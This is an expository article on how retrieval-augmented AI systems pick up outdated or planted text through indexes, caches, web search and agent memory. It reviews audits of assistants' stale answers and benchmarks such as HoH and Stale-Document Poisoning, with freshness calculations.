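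On questions that combine two facts from Wikipedia, GPT-3.5 gave 28.2 percent exact matches without retrieval, 39.4 with one search and 51.0 with FLARE. On yes-or-no questions that call for common sense, one search lowered the score from 72.9 percent to 68.6, while FLARE raised it to 77.3. Jiang and colleagues found no significant gain on two other sets, one of short dialogue replies and one of long explanations. FLARE can also miss changes in facts, because it searches only when the model's confidence is low. If the model learned the 60-day rule from many pages and generates it with high confidence, FLARE does not run a search.

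In agentic retrieval, the present form, the model controls the search itself. Mishra and colleagues describe it as a loop that starts with only the question in working memory. At each step, the model chooses to search with a query it writes, reason, use another tool or stop. The software adds the result to the working memory, and the next choice depends on everything there. FLARE discarded its earlier passages after each search, but an agent usually keeps them, so a false passage can influence later queries. If a planted forum post invents a name for the shop's refund scheme, the agent may search for that name and find more posts by the same person, which then seem to confirm the first.

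An agent can find much more of the relevant material than a single search. *AgenticRAG* (2026) compares the two on BRIGHT, a test of difficult searches. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent's first result covered 49.6 percent of the relevant material, compared with 8.41 percent for the single search. The agent made between four and five tool calls per question and used 2.6 times as many tokens. On questions about company filings, it used 7.8 times as many tokens and answered 92 percent correctly, close to the 94 percent that the model reached when given the right evidence. Agentic search is also slow, taking 23 to 53 seconds per question in *RIT-RAG* (2026).

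An agent still needs a good index. Wang and colleagues gave one agent only the tools to list folders, search for exact words and open files, which is how coding agents commonly work. On 150 questions, the agent scored 87.1 in the smallest collection, compared with 81.3 for plain BM25. In the largest, it scored 36.9, compared with 54.8 for BM25, and often failed to find any relevant document. When they replaced its file tools with BM25 search, it scored 69.4 and used about a ninth of the tokens. The ranking that put the shop's old article in the top five therefore matters as much for an agent, although an agent can search again for a newer page if it has a reason to.

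### Web pages and the agent's own notes

Many agents can search the web as well as a document store. As with adding the shop's forum, this provides newer text but from unknown authors. According to a practitioner's blog post, *Codex CLI Web Search Integration and Knowledge-Augmented Agents* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, searches a cached index that OpenAI maintains unless the user selects live pages. A later post on the same blog, *Indexed Web Search* (2026), describes a compromise from June 2026 in which the agent sends live queries but opens only addresses that OpenAI's server approves. OpenAI warns in its system card for GPT-5-Codex that web search exposes the model to untrusted text.

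OpenAI lets its agents automatically fetch addresses that an independent web crawler has already recorded. This check is meant to stop an agent from leaking a user's secrets inside a specially constructed address, but the page at an approved address can still be outdated or hostile.

Agents also retrieve from stored notes. Mishra and colleagues describe long-term memory as a store of embeddings of past experiences, which the agent searches much as a RAG system searches documents. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and Lumer, 2026) compared exact text search with embedding search on 116 questions about earlier conversations. Exact search was generally more accurate, though the results also depended strongly on the software around the model.

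These notes can remain after their sources are changed or deleted. Suppose the shop's assistant noted in August that customers have 60 days to return a purchase. When the employee replaces the returns page in September, the note doesn't change, and the assistant may retrieve it in October. The assistant may also have recorded the forum's false refund notice as fact, without the forum's address. Deleting the post would not delete the note, and a filter that excludes the forum would miss it because the note doesn't include its source.

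### Whether long contexts make retrieval unnecessary

Some developers would skip the search and load every document into the context. GPT-3.5 and early versions of GPT-4 accepted between about 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, whereas GPT-5.5 accepts up to 1.05 million, according to Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026). *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, their paper, compares loading everything with embedding search on 162 safety questions about three factory machines, using two small GPT-5.4 models. Loading all three manuals, about 248,000 tokens, gave 73.1 percent correct answers and embedding search gave 65.4 percent, a statistically significant difference. Loading everything cost 26 times as much per question, about 12 cents against less than half a cent, but took no longer.

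In Banerjee and colleagues' test with eleven papers, full text also beat the better of two retrieval methods, by 0.05 to 0.13 for all five models. *LongR* (2026) reports that a model specially trained for long inputs outperformed both simple and agentic retrieval, though its developers ran the comparison themselves. But results vary. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) finds that longer input can reduce performance even when the model has located the right text. *Route Before Retrieve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a model choose between full text and retrieval for each question, using only details such as the document's type, length and opening lines. When the smallest model tested answered the questions, loading the full document gave a strictly better answer than retrieval for only 18 percent of them.

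If a collection fits into the context and the operator can pay, loading all of it is probably more accurate at present than selecting passages. Many collections don't fit. The largest one that Wang and colleagues searched would fill GPT-5.5's context about 570 times. *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026) reports that the developers of a regulatory compliance system still had to select passages after context limits grew, because of cost, delay and competition for the model's attention.

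Loading everything into the context also leaves the problems of outdated context and injection unsolved. As *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) points out, a long-context model keeps its knowledge cutoff, so someone still has to supply newer text and remove what it replaces. If the shop loads its whole help section, the context is certain to include the new returns page, which a search might miss, but it will also include the outdated 2023 article. Loading the entire forum makes injection easier, because a fraudster's post then reaches the assistant without having to rank highly for the customer's question.

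### The stages and their weak points

Old and planted text can enter at different stages, and replacing a source page corrects only some of them.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves | What can be out of date | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and splitting | Source documents | Passages, with any dates and titles the software keeps | Pages that nobody has revised | Everyone who can edit a source, including forum users |
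| Indexing | Passages | Embeddings and word lists | Entries for pages that have since changed or gone | The operator, and anyone else with access to the database |
| Search and reranking | A question or a rewritten query | A short ranked list | A query that an agent based on old knowledge | The user and the agent; authors of sources influence the ranking through their wording |
| Live web search | A query or an address | Search results and page text | Cached copies and neglected pages | Anyone who can publish on the web |
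| Agent memory | Notes from earlier work | Notes that match the present task | Conclusions from pages that have since changed | The agent, and indirectly anyone whose text it has read |
| Context assembly | Instructions, question, passages and notes | One text | The developer's instructions, and passages from earlier rounds | The developer and the user directly; authors of sources through their passages |
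| Writing and citing | The assembled text | An answer, often with citations | The model's parametric memory | The model's developer, through training |

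## How a document store falls behind the world

The 2020 experiments used a fixed copy of Wikipedia, but Lewis and colleagues replaced it once to test whether the answers would change. They built a second index from a December 2016 copy and listed 82 world leadership posts whose holders had changed between then and December 2018. They asked the same trained model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index in turn.

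| Index | Answers that matched the 2016 leader | Answers that matched the 2018 leader |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The experiment showed that an operator can update what the system knows without retraining anything, and that the answers to these questions came mostly from the retrieved text, since parametric memory was the same in both runs. With the newer index, about ten of the 82 answers still matched the leader from 2016, and one in five matched neither leader. Lewis and colleagues don't explain the ten, but the newer Wikipedia still describes former leaders, and BART may also have retained some of them from training.

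Lewis and colleagues replaced the entire index, so the system never searched both copies of Wikipedia together. Most operators instead add or correct pages one at a time, so old and new statements about the same thing end up side by side. The result can be much worse than a full replacement. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, found that adding one obsolete statement to a context that held the current one cut a small model's accuracy from 100 percent to 44.6 percent. Lewis and colleagues also knew which 82 facts had changed, whereas an operator usually has no such list.

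### Where outdated passages come from

The simplest cause is a delay in indexing. When someone edits a source, the store keeps the old text until software processes the source again. Amazon's Bedrock service, which hosts document stores for RAG systems, requires a sync after every change to the files, according to AWS's *Modify a data source for your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base*. Each sync processes only the files added, changed or removed since the last one, so operators have little reason to delay it.

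A sync doesn't help if the old version is still among the sources. Suppose the shop keeps its rules in files, and the employee uploads the 30-day rule as a new file without removing the old one. After a sync, the document store contains both rules, so it matches its sources exactly but contradicts itself. Removing the old file isn't always right, because the customer who bought his coat in August still needs the old rule. *PACMI* (2026), a proposal for managing agents' memories, similarly notes that outdated memories may remain valid as historical records.

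Deleting a source can also leave its passages in the store. Microsoft calls these "orphan documents" in its instructions for Azure AI Search, a search service that RAG systems can use as their store. With some data sources, the operator has to mark a document as deleted, run the indexing software, and only then delete the document. If the operator deletes it first, the software has no mark to read, and someone must remove the passages by hand after finding each one's key, often a long generated string. Microsoft's *Manage a data deletion detection policy* warns that an item deleted from Cosmos DB, one of the company's databases, may stay in the search index unless the operator has set up a policy to track deletions.

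Splitting documents into passages adds another place where deletion can fail. Greentree, a user of Microsoft's service, described in *Document not deleted when Blob is removed using Indexers* a setup with two indexes, one filled by the software that splits documents and the other by the software that indexes the resulting passages. When someone removed a file, its entries disappeared from the first index but stayed in the second. One user's report doesn't show how common the fault is. Sometimes the leftover data is intentional. AWS offers a "Retain" setting that keeps the embeddings in the database after the operator deletes the data source.

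Caches cause a similar problem for assistants that read the web. Anthropic warns that its web fetch tool stores copies of pages to save time, so it may not return the latest version. Each result includes the time of retrieval, but the model can't tell from this when the page was last revised. *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information*, a developer's account from Classmethod, describes a probable case. Claude, Anthropic's model, linked to the correct page of Slack's documentation but insisted that it set a limit of 101 rows and 10,000 characters. The live page gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters.

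Operators sometimes choose cached pages for security. OpenAI offers some organisations an offline web search for ChatGPT that uses only pages in OpenAI's index or cache. They may use it as part of a security setting called Lockdown Mode. The age of the copies varies by site, language and region. Results may not include the time when OpenAI cached the page, according to OpenAI's help page as quoted by the search-industry site Search Engine Roundtable.

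An agent's notes can become outdated even if no page has changed. Suppose a customer tells a shop's AI assistant that she lives near the Leeds branch, and the assistant notes that she prefers to return things there. Later she mentions that she has moved to Spain. The note no longer applies, though nothing she said contradicts it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which new information invalidates a stored memory. Models often accepted an outdated assumption when the user's question contained one, and they had difficulty recognising that a change in one part of a user's life affected related memories.

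The last cause is a source that nobody updates, such as the shop's help article from 2023. Re-indexing it, even every minute, would copy the same outdated 60-day rule. The fault lies outside the RAG system, so someone who knows the current rule has to correct the article.

### How often a copy matches its source

Of these causes, only indexing delays have a well-developed mathematical theory, because web search engines have the same problem. They search a copy of the web, and a program called a crawler must revisit each page to find out whether it has changed. In *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina calculated how much of such a copy is current at any time.

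Suppose a page changes at random moments, λ times a day on average, and the crawler visits it every I days. The probability that the page hasn't changed in the t days since the last visit is e^(−λt). This is 1 immediately after a visit and falls until the next one. Its average over the whole interval is the expected share of the time for which the copy is current, which Cho and Garcia-Molina call its freshness:

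$$\bar F=\frac{1}{I}\int_0^I e^{-\lambda t}\,dt=\frac{1-e^{-\lambda I}}{\lambda I}$$

For a page that changes once every 30 days on average, λ is 1/30. With weekly visits, λI is 7/30, or about 0.233, and the formula gives 0.208/0.233, or 0.89. An answer may draw on several passages, so the table also gives the probability that five passages from five such pages are all current.

| Visits | Freshness of one page | All five passages current |
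|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Weekly | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Every 30 days | 0.63 | 0.10 |

Weekly visits look adequate for one page but leave almost an even chance that at least one of the five passages is out of date. For a 0.9 probability that all five are current, the crawler would have to visit each page about every 30 hours. If it visits monthly, as often as the page changes on average, the copy is out of date more than a third of the time. Some months have two changes and others have none, and a change usually happens some time before the next visit.

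The last column is calculated for five passages whose pages change independently and are crawled at unrelated times. If the crawler visits all five pages together once a week, the probability rises slightly, from 0.56 to 0.59, because all the copies are freshest at the same time. If one decision changes all five pages at once, as a new returns rule might, the probability is 0.89, the same as for a single page. But any error is then present in all five copies, so comparing them would not reveal it.

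Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that a crawler with a limited number of visits keeps its copies fresher by visiting every page equally often than by visiting the fastest-changing pages most often. A copy of a page that changes nine times a day is out of date again soon after each visit, while a copy of a page that changes once a day stays current for longer. In one of their examples, five pages change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and the crawler can make five visits a day. The best plan visits the first four pages 1.15, 1.36, 1.35 and 1.14 times a day and never visits the fifth.

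That plan treats every page as equally important. It could be a bad plan for the shop, because the page that changes most might be the stock list, which customers ask about every day. Cho and Garcia-Molina acknowledged this limitation, and a preliminary result suggested that a page twice as important should get more visits, though not necessarily twice as many. Freshness also doesn't measure how long a copy has been outdated. Cho and Garcia-Molina measure that separately as age, the time since the first change that the copy missed.

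### Whether pages change at random

The formula assumes that changes follow a Poisson process, meaning they happen independently of each other at a constant average rate. To check this, Cho and Garcia-Molina used a crawler to visit about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day from February to June 1999. For pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the predicted distribution. Daily visits couldn't show how often a page changed within a day, and four months was too short to study pages that rarely change.

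In Cho and Garcia-Molina's 1999 data on popular web pages, about 23 percent changed more than once a day. From the observed mix of fast and slow pages, they predicted that a search engine visiting every page once a month would have a freshness of 0.57. The best visiting schedule would raise this to 0.62, while visiting pages in proportion to how often they change would lower it to 0.12. A firm's internal handbook probably changes much less often than these pages did.

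In *Microscale Evolution of Web Pages* (2008), Grimes and O'Brien selected 29,000 pages at Google that changed at least every two days on average and had a crawler fetch them every hour. Many pages changed at regular intervals of an hour or a day, and there were fewer changes at night and at weekends. Few pages fitted the Poisson model strictly, but only a small portion departed from it significantly, and Grimes and O'Brien called the evidence "somewhat inconclusive". When changes are regular, an operator can schedule a visit just after each one. The Poisson model is still the most standard assumption in research on crawling, according to *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025).

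Its other assumptions matter more for RAG. The formula gives every moment equal weight, but customers probably ask about a returns rule most often just after it changes, when the copy is most likely to be wrong. It also assumes that each visit immediately corrects every passage, but the orphan documents in Microsoft's service show that this is not always true. Most importantly, "fresh" means only that the copy matches the source, so the 2023 help article has a freshness of 1 for as long as nobody edits it.

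The formula can also exaggerate the problem, because many changes to a page don't affect any answer. Grimes and O'Brien counted a page as changed when a numerical fingerprint of its content shifted by a set amount. Nearly 20 percent of their pages fitted an hourly schedule better than the random model, and they wondered whether those updates were useful to readers. If the shop changes only the banner on its returns page every week, a month-old copy still gives the right return period.

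### A changed collection that still supported old answers

Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) found in *Still Fresh?* that a collection can change greatly and still support nearly all the old answers. They studied questions about LangChain, a framework for building applications with language models. They copied the code and documentation of ten related projects as of October 2024 and again as of October 2025, and split the files into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens. Over that year, the number of pieces from LangChain itself fell from 11,037 to 3,628.

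The 203 questions came from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. GPT-4o had broken the answers into 640 key facts. Kuissi and colleagues retrieved passages likely to be relevant from each copy and had another model, Cohere's Command A, judge whether any of them supported each fact. The 2025 copy supported 639 of the 640 facts, including every fact needed for 202 of the 203 questions.

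LangChain's share of the supporting pieces fell from 50.9 percent in 2024 to 24.8 percent in 2025, as much of the support moved to other projects. For a question about an error when loading PDF files, the number of supporting pieces rose from 12 to 26, and LlamaIndex, a competing framework, became the largest source. A store that held only LangChain's own files might therefore have done worse.

Kuissi and colleagues also compared how 14 retrieval models ranked on the two copies. Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree, and equals 1 when they are identical. It was 0.978 when they ranked the models by the share of relevant pieces among the top 50 results, so only one of the 91 pairs of models swapped places. It was 0.846 by a measure that also rewards variety near the top of the list, and 0.692 when they ranked the models by how many of the key facts the top 20 results covered.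 These figures are reassuring for anyone using the benchmark to choose a retrieval model, but they don't rule out a decline that affects all the models. Most models did score somewhat lower in 2025 by the measure that rewards variety.

The study is less reassuring for the operator of a document store, because Kuissi and colleagues rebuilt the collection in 2025 and judged it afresh instead of testing one left unchanged for a year. They also took the key facts from the old answers, so the test shows whether the new collection still supports what was a good answer in 2024, not whether that answer is still correct. The difference may often be small for programming questions, since a fix for an error in a particular version still works for that version.

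The difference is much larger for facts whose answers change. If the shop ran this test with "customers have 60 days" as a key fact, the forgotten 2023 article would support it, and the outdated store would pass. In the world leaders example, the test would make the opposite error and count a correct update as a failure, because an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia should no longer support a key fact from 2016 that names the president of Peru. Kuissi and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not extend to collections such as Wikipedia, where the answer can change, and suggest that such a test may need new key facts for each date.

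## What outdated passages do to search results and answers

An outdated passage in a document store causes harm only when a search returns it and a model uses it. Audits of commercial assistants confirm that users receive outdated answers, but an auditor sees only the question, the answer and any links, so often can't tell which step failed. Two benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test the steps separately, using passages known to be outdated.

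### Outdated answers from commercial assistants

One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent. The most common problem was sourcing, in 31 percent of answers, usually because the cited page didn't support the claim or the answer cited nothing, followed by accuracy, in 20 percent.

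Outdated answers fall within that 20 percent, along with invented details, altered quotations and other factual errors. The EBU and BBC call outdated information one of the most common issues but did not count it separately. When the broadcasters asked "Who is the Pope?", ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis in at least one answer, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. According to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster DW's own summary, an answer named Olaf Scholz as Chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office.

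These errors have different causes. In an answer about bird flu, Copilot wrote that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The search had returned an old page, and Copilot presented its content as current. In May 2025, Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility while citing a White House page with the correct information, so the search had worked but the model had misread the result. For the question about the Pope, ChatGPT cited an irrelevant Wikipedia article about the Finnish broadcaster Yle, and Gemini cited nothing. Both answers probably came from parametric memory. Of these examples, only the bird flu answer clearly shows context staleness.

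The ratings for individual questions give a rough idea of how much changing facts matter. The journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47 percent of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which changed as reports came in, and in 9 percent of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 football World Cup. But they also found such problems in 40 percent of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", which is hard for reasons that have little to do with dates.

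Other audits have found outdated answers too:

- The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* (2024) attributes some wrong answers about that year's European election to outdated data.
- The BBC's first audit, from February 2025, found ChatGPT naming Rishi Sunak as prime minister and Nicola Sturgeon as first minister of Scotland after both had left office, as DIGIT reported.
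- Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked ChatGPT about tracing lost pensions and got a referral to a service that no longer exists.

The assistants may be improving. The share of BBC-rated answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31 percent in the first audit to 25 percent in the 2025 round, although the two rounds used different versions of the products. Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that a Polish repeat of the audit produced similar results to the international one. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact now scores timeliness as a separate criterion in its chatbot testing. For the project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed that a policy had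 changed. The report covers only 22 questions, but asking them daily can show how long an outdated answer persists.

### Questions made from edits to Wikipedia

To measure the effect of an outdated passage, researchers need questions with a known old answer and a known new one. *HoH* ("How Outdated information Harms"; Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) collected 96,124 such questions by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024.

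Software first found about 3.7 million pairs of sentences that differed between one month's copy of an article and the next. Simple rules removed the pairs in which only a pronoun, a spelling or a common phrase had changed. A small language model, trained on about 2,000 human-labelled pairs, then judged whether each remaining edit altered a fact. About 134,000 did, or 3.6 percent of the original pairs, so most edits would not have made a stored copy wrong. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B then wrote a question about each altered fact, with one answer from the old sentence and another from the new. Further checks removed about a quarter of these questions.

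For example, one question is who currently holds the post of Master of the Horse in the British royal household. The old answer is Lord de Mauley and the new one is Lord Ashton of Hyde. Some questions are less natural, such as one about which match the Jamaican football team had played when someone last updated its statistics. In a manual check of 500 questions, at least 98 percent met each quality criterion. The dates in the benchmark show when the Wikipedia article changed, which may be well after the fact itself changed.

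### Search finds the old version as easily as the new one

Ouyang and colleagues put the current and earlier versions of the articles into one search engine, which ranked them with BM25, the word-matching formula. The top five results included a current document for 87.1 percent of the questions and an outdated one for 88.4 percent. Two versions of an article may differ in a single detail, like the shop's two returns pages.

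They then added a Gaussian decay, which lowers a document's score as it ages, slowly at first and then much faster. The share of questions with an outdated document in the top five fell to 49.5 percent, but the share with a current document also fell, to 70.2 percent. Even the top 50 results with the decay included a current document for only 82.9 percent of questions, fewer than the top five did without the decay.

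Ouyang and colleagues don't explain the loss, but one possible reason is that correct pages can be old too. Suppose the decay multiplies a document's score by ½ at an age of 30 days. On this curve, the factor is ½⁴, or about 0.06, at 60 days, and ½¹⁶, or almost zero, at 120 days. The entry for Lord Ashton is dated July 2024 and was still correct in November, but a decay this steep would have ranked it below almost any newer page that mentioned horses. A gentler curve would keep more of the correct pages, but also more of the outdated ones.

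The next steps didn't separate current versions from outdated ones either. The search engine's top 20 results, with the decay, included a current document for 78.4 percent of questions and an outdated one for 59.0 percent. After an embedding model and a reranker picked five passages, the figures were 77.5 and 56.8 percent. Ouyang and colleagues also tried two published methods for time-aware retrieval. The stricter one, MRAG, cut the share of questions with an outdated passage in the top five from 55.1 to 5.7 percent, but it also cut the share with a current passage from 73.1 to 31.8 percent.

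### One outdated passage beside a correct one

Since searches often return both versions, Ouyang and colleagues next tested whether models can choose between them. Their prompt gave the model a good chance. It stated today's date and the date when each document was last modified, told the model to give an up-to-date answer, and asked it to reply "Unsure" if it wasn't sure. A correct answer scored +1, an admission of uncertainty 0 and a wrong answer −1, so the average, multiplied by 100, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. (Ouyang and colleagues label all wrong answers "harmful", a strong word for an old football statistic.)

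The fairest comparison gives the model seven passages in both versions. In the first, it reads one correct passage and six irrelevant ones that are similar in meaning to the question. In the second, an outdated passage replaces one of the irrelevant ones.

| Model | Correct passage with six irrelevant | Correct passage with one outdated and five irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.0 | 63.9 |
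| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.2 | 33.4 |
| GPT-4o (1,000 questions) | 88.0 | 63.6 |

Irrelevant passages barely affect the larger models. For Llama-70B, increasing their number from one to six lowered the score by about one point, whereas replacing one of them with an outdated passage lowered it by 24 points and raised the share of wrong answers from 4.6 to 15.9 percent. When the question asks for the Master of the Horse, an outdated passage gives the model a name to copy in exactly the form requested, while an irrelevant passage about British royal officials doesn't name one.

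The results are much worse when the correct passage is missing. Without any documents, Llama-70B replied "Unsure" to 62.0 percent of the questions and gave wrong answers to 28.6 percent. With one outdated and one irrelevant passage, it replied "Unsure" to only 5.0 percent and was wrong on 83.1 percent. Qwen-7B replied "Unsure" to 97.2 percent of the questions without documents and was wrong on 2.1 percent, but the outdated passage raised its share of wrong answers to 71.2 percent. These errors are hard to blame on the models, because a person with only last month's page about the Master of the Horse would also name Lord de Mauley, though a careful person might mention the page's date.

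### The order of the passages

Sorting the passages by date is a cheap change that an operator might expect to help. Ouyang and colleagues tested it with one correct and one outdated passage and no others:

| Model | Sorted by relevance | Newest first | Oldest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73.0 | 83.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.9 | 55.6 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.9 | 7.8 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o (1,000 questions) | 65.5 | 58.0 | 71.4 |

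Newest-first order raised Llama-70B's score by 11 points and lowered Qwen-7B's by 26. The most likely explanation is that Llama-70B gives more weight to the first passage and Qwen-7B to the last, in which case the passages' positions had more influence than their dates. With five irrelevant passages added, Qwen-7B's newest-first score fell to −2.8, which means it gave more wrong answers than right ones. Llama-8B had benefited from newest-first order, but with the irrelevant passages added it scored 32.5, against 49.2 when passages were sorted by relevance. The order made little difference for GPT-4o. Operators therefore have to test the order with their own model and usual number of passages, and test it again after changing either.

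The models in HoH date from 2024, and newer ones may handle dates better. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that the benchmark is unusually hard in one respect, because its outdated passages are earlier versions of the same article and so resemble the correct passages more closely than most old web pages would. The shop's 2023 help article, with its old layout and perhaps an old product name, might be easier to recognise as outdated. But few real systems give a model an accurate modification date for every passage.

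### When the model already knew the answer

In HoH, the two passages conflicted mainly with each other, because the models could rarely give the current answer without documents (Llama-70B got 9.4 percent of the questions right). A retrieved passage can also contradict something the model learned correctly in training, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. Earlier studies often created these conflicts by replacing a name in a passage or writing false evidence. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) instead used real statements that had once been correct.

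They collected 317 "knowledge reversals", cases in which official advice or rules had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For example, beta blockers were once standard after a heart attack even for patients whose hearts still pumped normally, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice. In law, American courts deferred to federal agencies under the *Chevron* doctrine for four decades, until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024.

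Ahmed and colleagues first asked each model the question without any document and kept only the questions it answered correctly. They then asked again with one outdated document and measured how often the model abandoned the right answer:

$$P_m=\frac{1}{|E_m|}\sum_{i\in E_m}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_m(q_i,d_i)\neq y_i^{*}\right]$$

Here Eₘ is the set of questions that model m answers correctly on its own, qᵢ is a question, dᵢ is the outdated document, ŷₘ is the answer the model gives with that document, and yᵢ* is the current answer. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 otherwise. Ahmed and colleagues call the result the poisoning rate, although the documents were not planted. It excludes questions the model gets wrong on its own, so it isolates the effect of the document and is not the share of all answers that are wrong.

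With a neutral prompt that gave only the document's year and recommendation, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 19 of 51 correct medical answers (37 percent) and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 16 of 53 (30 percent). When Ahmed and colleagues added an instruction to follow the documentation if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the numbers rose to 38 of 51 (75 percent) for Qwen and 35 of 53 (66 percent) for Llama, and no answer improved. Even without that instruction, a heading that called the document the "most current" raised Qwen's rate from 37 to 61 percent, but it had no clear effect on Llama. A developer who labels all retrieved text as current may therefore make outdated text more persuasive.

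Under the neutral prompt, the small Qwen model's rate ranged from 29 percent in software to 44 percent in law, while the small Llama model's was about 15 to 17 percent outside medicine. With the instruction, the rates for four open models ranged from 17 to 91 percent. The highest came from a large model, Llama-3.1-70B, which abandoned 58 of 64 correct medical answers, so a larger model was not reliably safer.

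GPT-5.5, a much newer model, answered at least 92 percent of the questions in each subject correctly on its own, but an outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine. Ahmed and colleagues don't state which prompt they used, but they discuss this result with those for the explicit instruction, so GPT-5.5 had probably been told to prefer the document to its own knowledge. If so, the result reflects the model following instructions as much as trusting the document too readily. The document overturned a smaller share of correct answers in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15).

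Operators have reason to give such instructions, since they keep outdated parametric memory out of the answers. But the documents in this experiment were barer than those in most real systems. Each was one line with a year and a recommendation, with no other passage for comparison and no surrounding text that might indicate the advice was old.

### How often current documents help

The same tendency to follow documents makes retrieval useful. Ahmed and colleagues repeated the medical test with documents that gave the current recommendation, using the prompt with the explicit instruction. Of six open models, four answered all 87 questions correctly and two answered 86 correctly. With the documents, each model corrected 97 to 100 percent of the answers it had got wrong on its own, and no correct answer became wrong.

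Twelve models scored between 88 and 100 percent on medical reversals from long before their training, but only between 61 and 90 percent on recent ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100 percent on the older reversals and 87 percent on the recent ones. Retrieval is supposed to close this gap, though the two sets contain different questions, so the recent ones may simply be harder.

The two medical experiments together give a rough idea of how clean a document store has to be. Llama-70B answered 64 of the 87 questions correctly on its own. A current document for every question would gain it 23 correct answers, and an outdated one would cost it 58. If p is the probability that the retrieved document is outdated, retrieval gains 23(1 − p) answers on average and loses 58p. It helps overall as long as

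$$p<\frac{23}{23+58}\approx 0.28$$

The weaker Qwen-7B could gain 35 answers and lose 39, so its limit is 0.47. If GPT-5.5 received the same 87 medical questions, it could gain at most four answers and lose 74, so its limit would be about 0.05. A better model has less to gain from a current document but can lose more to an outdated one. An operator who upgrades the model without removing outdated documents from the store could therefore get worse answers than the new model would give without retrieval.

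This calculation assumes that the model retrieves a single document and is told to follow it. It also applies only to questions that the model might answer from training. A model usually doesn't know a particular shop's return period, for example. Under HoH's scoring, a wrong answer cancels out a right one, so if the model would admit it doesn't know without retrieval, retrieval helps as long as more than half of the documents are current.

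### Dates alone and stated end dates

A model could avoid this trade-off by following current documents and ignoring outdated ones, but it would have to tell them apart. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models can do this, using 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old rule ended. They gave each model the same old document, question and two possible answers twice, changing only the date given as today's. The old answer was right when that date fell before the rule change and wrong when it fell after.

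They scored the models by how much more often they gave the old answer while it was still right:

$$G_m=R_m(\text{valid})-R_m(\text{superseded})$$

where Rₘ is the share of questions to which model m gives the old answer. A model that always follows the document scores 0, as does one that always ignores it. A model that changes its answer every time the rule has changed scores 1. In two further conditions, the prompt also stated when the old rule stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

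| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The large models switched answers almost perfectly when the prompt included the end date, and hardly at all when it didn't. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models have the dates but fail to use them. That seems too harsh, because the dates-only prompt didn't contain the information needed to choose the right answer. For example, a model that reads a returns page from 2023 and learns that today is 10 October can't work out from those two dates that the rule changed on 1 September, and neither could a new employee.

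The experiment shows that a document's date is a poor substitute for its validity interval, and that large models can use the interval if they have it. The small models often failed even with it, although they only had to compare two dates.

Ahmed and colleagues also copied the two large models' internal activity at the position of today's date from one version of a prompt to the other, and the model's preference between the two answers shifted accordingly. Copying the activity around the document's own date had almost no effect. The shift is less surprising because a swap at the first layer comes close to editing the date in the prompt. More informatively, some of the components that carried the date's influence to the answer also took part in ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers. The models apparently treat an end date as a threshold, like any other number. The analysis covered only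 20 questions per model, chosen because the model already answered them as expected.

A model may recognise a passage as outdated and still be misled by it. In a separate test, Llama-8B classified all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded. It had answered 53 of the 87 questions correctly by itself, but when told to follow the document, it failed to give the current answer to 35 of those 53. Its classifications were also not very accurate, since it rejected 39 of the 87 current recommendations too. Ouyang and colleagues found a similar problem with Llama-70B, which answered wrongly 35.9 percent of the time on questions where it could identify the outdated answer as outdated but did not accept the current answer as current.

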